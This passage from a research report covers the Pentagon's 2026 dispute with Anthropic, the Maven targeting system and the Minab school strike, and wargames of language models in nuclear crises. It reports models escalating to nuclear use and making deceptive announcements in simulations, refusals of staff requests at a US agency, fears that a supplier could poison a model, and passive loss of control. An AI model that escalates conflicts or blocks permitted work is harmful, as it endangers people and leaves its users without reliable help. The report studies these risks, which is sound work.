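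Even complete plans would not reliably show what militaries do in practice. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, for example, missed its main goal. Hegseth's 30-day target could fail for ordinary reasons, such as slow security approvals or old networks. Plans can also understate how much militaries use AI, because officers may start to rely on a tool long before anyone writes a policy for it.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether the armed forces follow the written limits. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that the evidence is often hidden from Congress and the public. Because suppliers own many of the systems, the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor how they perform.

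## Case report: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Redactions hide much of what AI companies have agreed with the Pentagon, but a lawsuit has made one negotiation more public than most. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from defence work. The dispute is unusually direct evidence of who decides how armed forces use a frontier model when the supplier disagrees.

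### How the negotiations broke down

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance.

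In autumn 2025, while discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them.

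Hegseth, whose January strategy made "any lawful use" a standard contract term, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would imply that the military needed Claude, even though the supply-chain declaration would imply that Claude endangered it.

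Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

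The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the law, not company executives, should set military policy. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

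In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic objects to the use of a national security law against an American company over its public statements and its position in contract talks.

The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. In November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's account of the talks includes only the two limits.

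### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, because it feared that suppliers could introduce malicious code into military systems. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them.

The newer law, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies can challenge decisions under it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two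 courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early order | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Left it in force on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Position in November 2026 | Court order blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

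Lin's March order also suspended Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious because the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict".

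### Why Lin found retaliation

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's entire written justification was a four-page memo that Michael completed one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

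Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found no sign that the company planned to do so. She thought the government's behaviour also contradicted its fears. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities.

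The designation also failed on narrower grounds. Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, not open disagreements over contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

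The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused without making a public statement. The timing doesn't show whether this is true, because Amodei's public statement was both a criticism and a refusal, and Hegseth had already set a deadline for the following day. The language of the memo and the social media posts is much stronger evidence of retaliation. Lin's ruling still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier.

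### Why the appeals court disagreed

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on how Anthropic designs Claude. The company says it builds in restrictions that stop the model from doing some tasks. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions on work it considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". They said the question under the 2018 act was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

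This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no access to Claude after delivery. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. A much milder problem had already occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some staff requests until Anthropic helped fix it.

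The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before using it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. These tests should catch many unwanted refusals, but they can't cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that concern applies to every frontier model, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than similar models.

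The majority also held that the Pentagon had shown no milder measure would be enough. It accepted that the Pentagon had not given Anthropic a required chance to respond, but said this had not affected the outcome. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but it disagreed with her view that the government was punishing speech. It thought the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

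Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic made a similar objection when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says in the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power". The objection has force, because every software company decides what its products will and won't do.

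The ruling could also discourage companies from making AI that refuses illegal orders. On the majority's reasoning, a defence secretary could probably treat it as a supply-chain risk if a model refused to help with an operation that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved but a court might find illegal. Yet such refusals are one of the proposed safeguards against a coup.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court had not announced a decision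 when he wrote.

### What a supplier controls after delivery

The evidence in the California case suggests that Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a tool that scored the prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might have learned of it only from a leak. A supplier has more influence when it trains a model and when it decides whether to provide the next one than it does while the model is in use.

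Michael thought Anthropic wanted more control than this. He said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's concern was still reasonable, because a commander who had to call a supplier during an operation would depend on that supplier's judgment.

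### Replacing one model

Michael said in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". In early March, its chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Work on Maven, the military's main AI targeting system, had moved months earlier. In early October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took about seven months, and during part of that time the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran.

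OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's deadline, and other rivals followed. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon did have several usable alternatives.

A seven-month removal gives a supplier limited leverage. Anthropic could not switch off the models it had delivered, so it could pressure the Pentagon only by withholding new ones. A military that went seven months without updates would lose roughly the average lead that American models have had over Chinese ones. That loss would be serious in a long contest, but it would not stop an operation already under way.

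Other parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. On 27 October the company announced a 40 percent discount for federal, state and local bodies and said about 500 government organisations used Claude, according to Business Today. Lin also cites news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The government seems to have been more flexible about a model it could not easily replace.

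### Google's refusal in 2018

Eight years earlier, Google had decided not to renew a military contract, under pressure from its staff. It had been supplying AI to Project Maven, then a programme for analysing drone footage. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against the work, and in June the company said it would let the contract lapse. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon did not punish Google, and other companies, including Palantir, carried on with Maven.

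Google returned to military work in stages. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles, and in July 2025 it signed its AI contract with the Pentagon.

Google left a programme, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep working for the Pentagon but rule out two uses. In both cases, rivals did the work instead. Google's ban on weapons lasted less than seven years, while Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old. Google dropped its ban without any known threat from the government, so commercial opportunity and a change in politics may be enough to end a refusal.

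### Compliance and survival

The dispute offers some support for the view that the state can make AI companies comply. Hegseth got access to rival models for classified work, and every supplier has seen the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon.

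Anthropic itself did not comply. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the act allows the government to force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejects. Excluding Anthropic gave the Pentagon no new control over Claude.

Anthropic also survived. It had estimated that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had suspended the widest measures within a month, so she gave little weight to the company's later growth. Before her order, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working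 with it. A company that sold mainly to the military could have failed under the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

Competition among AI companies helps explain both outcomes. Anthropic had enough other customers to keep growing without the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could keep using frontier AI because several of Anthropic's rivals had good models. The refusal kept Anthropic out of work it opposed, but did much less to limit what the military could do. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would restrain the military more, and the government would have a much stronger reason to compel it to comply.

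Anthropic has refused the Pentagon's terms for nine months without collapsing, and the Pentagon replaced the company's model in about seven. One case shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen. Both depended on American conditions, including judges who could block the president's orders and rival suppliers ready to step in. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse in public and win in court. The case is also weak evidence of what Washington would do if it believed that one model could bring a decisive strategic advantage, because Hegseth thought he could replace the software in dispute.

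## Observation: AI systems in current military use

The Maven Smart System, American targeting software built by the data company Palantir, is probably the best-documented military AI system in current use. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage that Google left in 2018, and now supports most of the kill chain. It relied on Claude until the Pentagon switched to other models.

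### How Maven turns data into a strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the process from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The process works roughly as follows.

1. Data come in. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has since added more. The data can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports.
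2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
3. The software shows these detections on one live map, together with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians.
4. Language models answer questions in plain English, read documents that users upload, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.
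5. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through drones or satellites.

Palantir says that people select and approve every target, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But they choose from what the software shows them, and it is much easier for an officer to reject a bad suggestion than to notice a good option that the software left out.

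Maven saves a great deal of labour. Drew Cukor, who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people on targeting performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, so the saving in combat may be smaller.

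Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, according to Pentagon official James Mazol, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran, but the number of users had already grown about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after, so the later growth may only have continued the earlier trend.

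Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO bought a version for its own operational command in 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September, and put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of it.

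### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

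These rates do not show whether the targets were the right ones or how long anyone spent on each, because staff prepared many of them in advance and several teams could work at once. The totals also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the United States had in the region. Still, the figures are good evidence for the modest version of step 1, in which AI helps an army plan faster.

### The school in Minab

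On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other reports give totals as high as 175.

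Some facts do not depend on anonymous sources. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school grounds belonged to a neighbouring naval base until 2015. Commercial satellite images show walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play areas by 2018. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

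Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described the causes to Bloomberg anonymously. By their account, the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Central Command fed the old listing into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The order for an overwhelming attack left little time for checks, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. The officials could not explain why some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

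The officials also blamed staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not required, and it isn't clear that a review would have caught the error.

Others give different accounts:

- President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.
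- Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. They said its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".
- The White House dismissed the UN body and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News.

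Palantir's denial and the anonymous account could both be true. The original mistake was an old database entry, and Maven could have processed it as designed while its users trusted it to do more. After the strike, Palantir added tools that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already caught some anomalies. This suggests software might have caught the Minab error, but it does not show that Maven malfunctioned.

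If the officials are right, Minab is a small example of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. People relied on a system to check something it was not checking, and they hit a school without meaning to, even though no system acted against its instructions.

The Pentagon has released very little. In March, news organisations learned from leaks that a preliminary inquiry had blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency in May. Officials told Bloomberg that the full investigation had been almost complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes a further delay. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to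 withhold the findings until after the November elections. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon still had not published them by 26 November.

Even a supplier may not know what its model did. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

### Connecting every sensor and every weapon

Maven is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect American forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to link them with allies. The original goal was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", so that any weapon could use information from any radar, satellite or drone. If the Pentagon achieved this, it would have much of the network that a global-scale AI system would need.

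The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found slow progress on the plan. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) described it as in its early stages four years after it began. For *Defense Command and Control* (2025), GAO interviewed officials from the armed services and all 11 combatant commands. GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress, and that the services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. A senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now considered the original goal unrealistic and unhelpful.

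Much of the difficulty is administrative. In many operations centres, analysts still retype data by hand from one screen to another, partly because the data have different formats or classification levels. Officials classify so much that the services struggle to share information. GAO could find nobody working on this problem, and the leaders of CJADC2 said it was outside their responsibility. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026, which means it had not confirmed any action, though the Pentagon may have taken some.

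The audit may be out of date in one respect. GAO published it in April 2025, when Maven had perhaps a fifth of its present users. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Giving every command the same product could connect them without the framework that GAO wanted. Feinberg's memo treats Maven as such a product. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network.

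Much of the military's data remains scattered. The Chief Digital and AI Office is working with 800 data sources, and the agency that buys the military's supplies is still trying to establish a single authoritative source for its data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

Poor connections between military systems make a global-scale AI system harder to build, but they also lead to deaths. According to the anonymous account of Minab, linking two databases might have saved the children. The Pentagon therefore has strong humanitarian reasons to connect its systems, which would also bring them closer to forming a single one.

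### Wide but shallow use of chatbots

Most of the Pentagon's staff use AI through GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Nine months later, in September 2026, more than two million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the three million people who have access.

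The portal handles only unclassified work, some of it sensitive. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after officials said the two would soon follow Gemini, despite Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

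In September an unnamed official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil had no programming access, which would let other software use the models directly, and added, "I can't build agents."

The second complaint was already out of date, at least for simple agents. In March, Google added a tool that lets staff create agents by describing them in plain language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026). Staff have since created more than half a million, according to a Google-sponsored Defense One page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. But these agents do unclassified jobs such as listing action items and drafting award nominations. The official may have meant agents that can write and run code or work inside an email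 account.

It is less clear who has programming access. In November the head of a Pentagon task force said his team was using GenAI.mil, Maven and another data platform to build tools for military units, and that one agent had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Specialists can apparently build more than ordinary staff could in September, but his account does not show that everyone now has programming access.

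Mazol said that secure computing power is also one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, and that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

Training also has to catch up. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the Army gave a week of lessons on Maven to instructors who were preparing an eight-hour course for operators. The lessons ended on 27 February, the day before the war began. These instructors did not choose the targets in Iran, but people who learn a system in a hurry could easily misunderstand what it checks.

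This evidence only partly supports the critics' point about late adoption. The Pentagon was slow to connect its own data and add some commercial models, but quick to spread a tool once it worked. Maven had reached every combatant command and been used in a war before most of the surrounding plan existed.

### How much agents may do alone

Army Cyber Command is one of the few military organisations to describe publicly how it decides what an AI agent may do without approval. It began building agents in April 2026 for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and has since designed a team of them that helps to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, as saying in October that a person still checks all of the agents' work. The command plans to let agents do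 more alone as they prove reliable.

This is a sensible way to introduce a new tool, but it could also let a military remove human approval one task at a time. The Army is separately buying agents that can detect and respond to network attacks on their own. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, argued that fear should not hold the Army back, because attackers will use the technology anyway. The Pentagon's top AI officer described calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. Both statements support step 2, in which leaders seek AI because they fear falling behind.

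### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the clearest public evidence that people can approve AI-selected targets with very little review. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that about one in ten was wrong.

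The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, but there were several, and they described the same practice in detail. If they are right, in practice the software largely determined who became a target.

A second Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had once produced 100 targets in a day, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

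Ukraine's Delta puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map, much as Maven does. Some Ukrainian drones also use AI to steer the last stretch of an attack, because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. A soldier chooses the target beforehand but cannot call off the attack once the link is cut.

Russia may have gone further with a small drone called the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate, but it can also examine the drones' wreckage.

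China has a plan similar to CJADC2. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power call it "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network that uses AI would find weak points in US forces and direct joint strikes against them. These reports describe a concept from a rival's point of view, so they are weak evidence of what China has built.

### The four-part test

None of these systems meets all four parts of the definition of a global-scale AI system.

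| System | Wide ability | Worldwide reach | Authority to act | Single command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| GenAI.mil | Yes | Partly, through office work | No | No |
| Army cyber agents | No | Partly, through networks | No | Yes |
| Lavender and the Gospel | No | No | Officially no, perhaps in practice | Yes |
| Delta | No | No | No | Partly |
| V2U drone | No | No | Probably | No |
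| China's planned network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Worldwide reach is the condition closest to being met, because Maven already serves every American combatant command. Maven only partly meets the condition of single command, because one Pentagon office oversees the software but each commander uses it to run separate operations. The president and the defence secretary can give orders to all of those commanders, but they have no way to direct every operation through Maven itself.

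The authority condition is the farthest from being met, at least officially. The systems with the widest abilities need a person's approval to act, and the one that probably acts without it is a small drone with few other abilities. But authority could also change the fastest, because a commander could remove an approval step with a written order, whereas Maven needed years of software work and contracts to achieve worldwide reach.

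Secrecy also makes authority the hardest part for outsiders to assess. They can learn how many people use Maven and which commands have it, but not how long an officer looks at each target, how many people check it, or how often they reject the software's recommendations. Even a rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean the recommendations were excellent or nobody was really checking. The Pentagon could answer much of this for Minab by publishing the times and approvals recorded for that target.

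Secrecy also distorts the comparison between countries. The details about Lavender come from officers who spoke without permission, and those about the V2U and China's network come from rivals. The United States may look closest to a global-scale AI system partly because its officials talk about their systems at public conferences.

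## Simulated crises, exercises with people, and surveys

Outside researchers can't watch officers choose targets with Maven, but they can put AI models and people into invented crises and record every choice. Armed forces have long used such exercises, called wargames, to study possible wars. Wargames show how players tend to act under the game's rules, and surveys show what people believe, but neither measures how often real defence leaders would act the same way.

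### Eight countries run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day it chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The study ran 150 simulations, with five models each playing ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

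Rivera and colleagues scored every action, from −2 for easing tension to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the simulations that began at peace, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. All the models tended to build up their countries' armed forces, although disarming would have improved other measures such as political stability. This looks like step 2 of the argument, in which leaders seek an advantage because they fear their rivals. But the instructions described some countries as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it, so the rivalry came partly from the instructions.

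GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." It also hadn't learned to follow instructions, so some of its choices may have reflected confusion rather than aggression. But the gap suggests that ordinary training adds a good deal of restraint, and a military could lose some of that restraint by asking for a model that rarely refuses.

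### Nuclear crises between two models

Those five models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all.

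On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it would do, and the announcement could be false. Before choosing, a model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's move.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind designed for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which would hit the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

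| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A defence ministry that tested such a model without time pressure could greatly underestimate how likely it is to escalate in a war.

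### What the games rewarded

Payne's rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so a concession almost automatically lost ground. The briefing described one leader as willing to take high risks, and in some scenarios a country was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting. This shows that the setting didn't fully determine their behaviour, but it could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

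The game also included accidents, which gave a nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more forceful. No accident made a move milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, objects that Payne's totals include 46 of these accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents that occurred after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war. The objection is weaker for tactical strikes, because the models often explained why they chose them.

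Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models fail to de-escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and little of it deals with how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if rivals believe the threat. They discuss their doubts in private, so the training data doesn't include those discussions.

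Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what today's leaders would do. But a ministry that takes advice from a model needs evidence about that model, and such games can provide it.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers another explanation. League and Dawson, who work at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

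They ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know the cause. The first two versions might also have stayed calm because the players could invent moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the type of move. If goals turn out to be the cause, armed forces would still have a problem, because they would normally give an AI system a goal.

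Models can also repeat history instead of responding to events. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

### Thousands of single decisions

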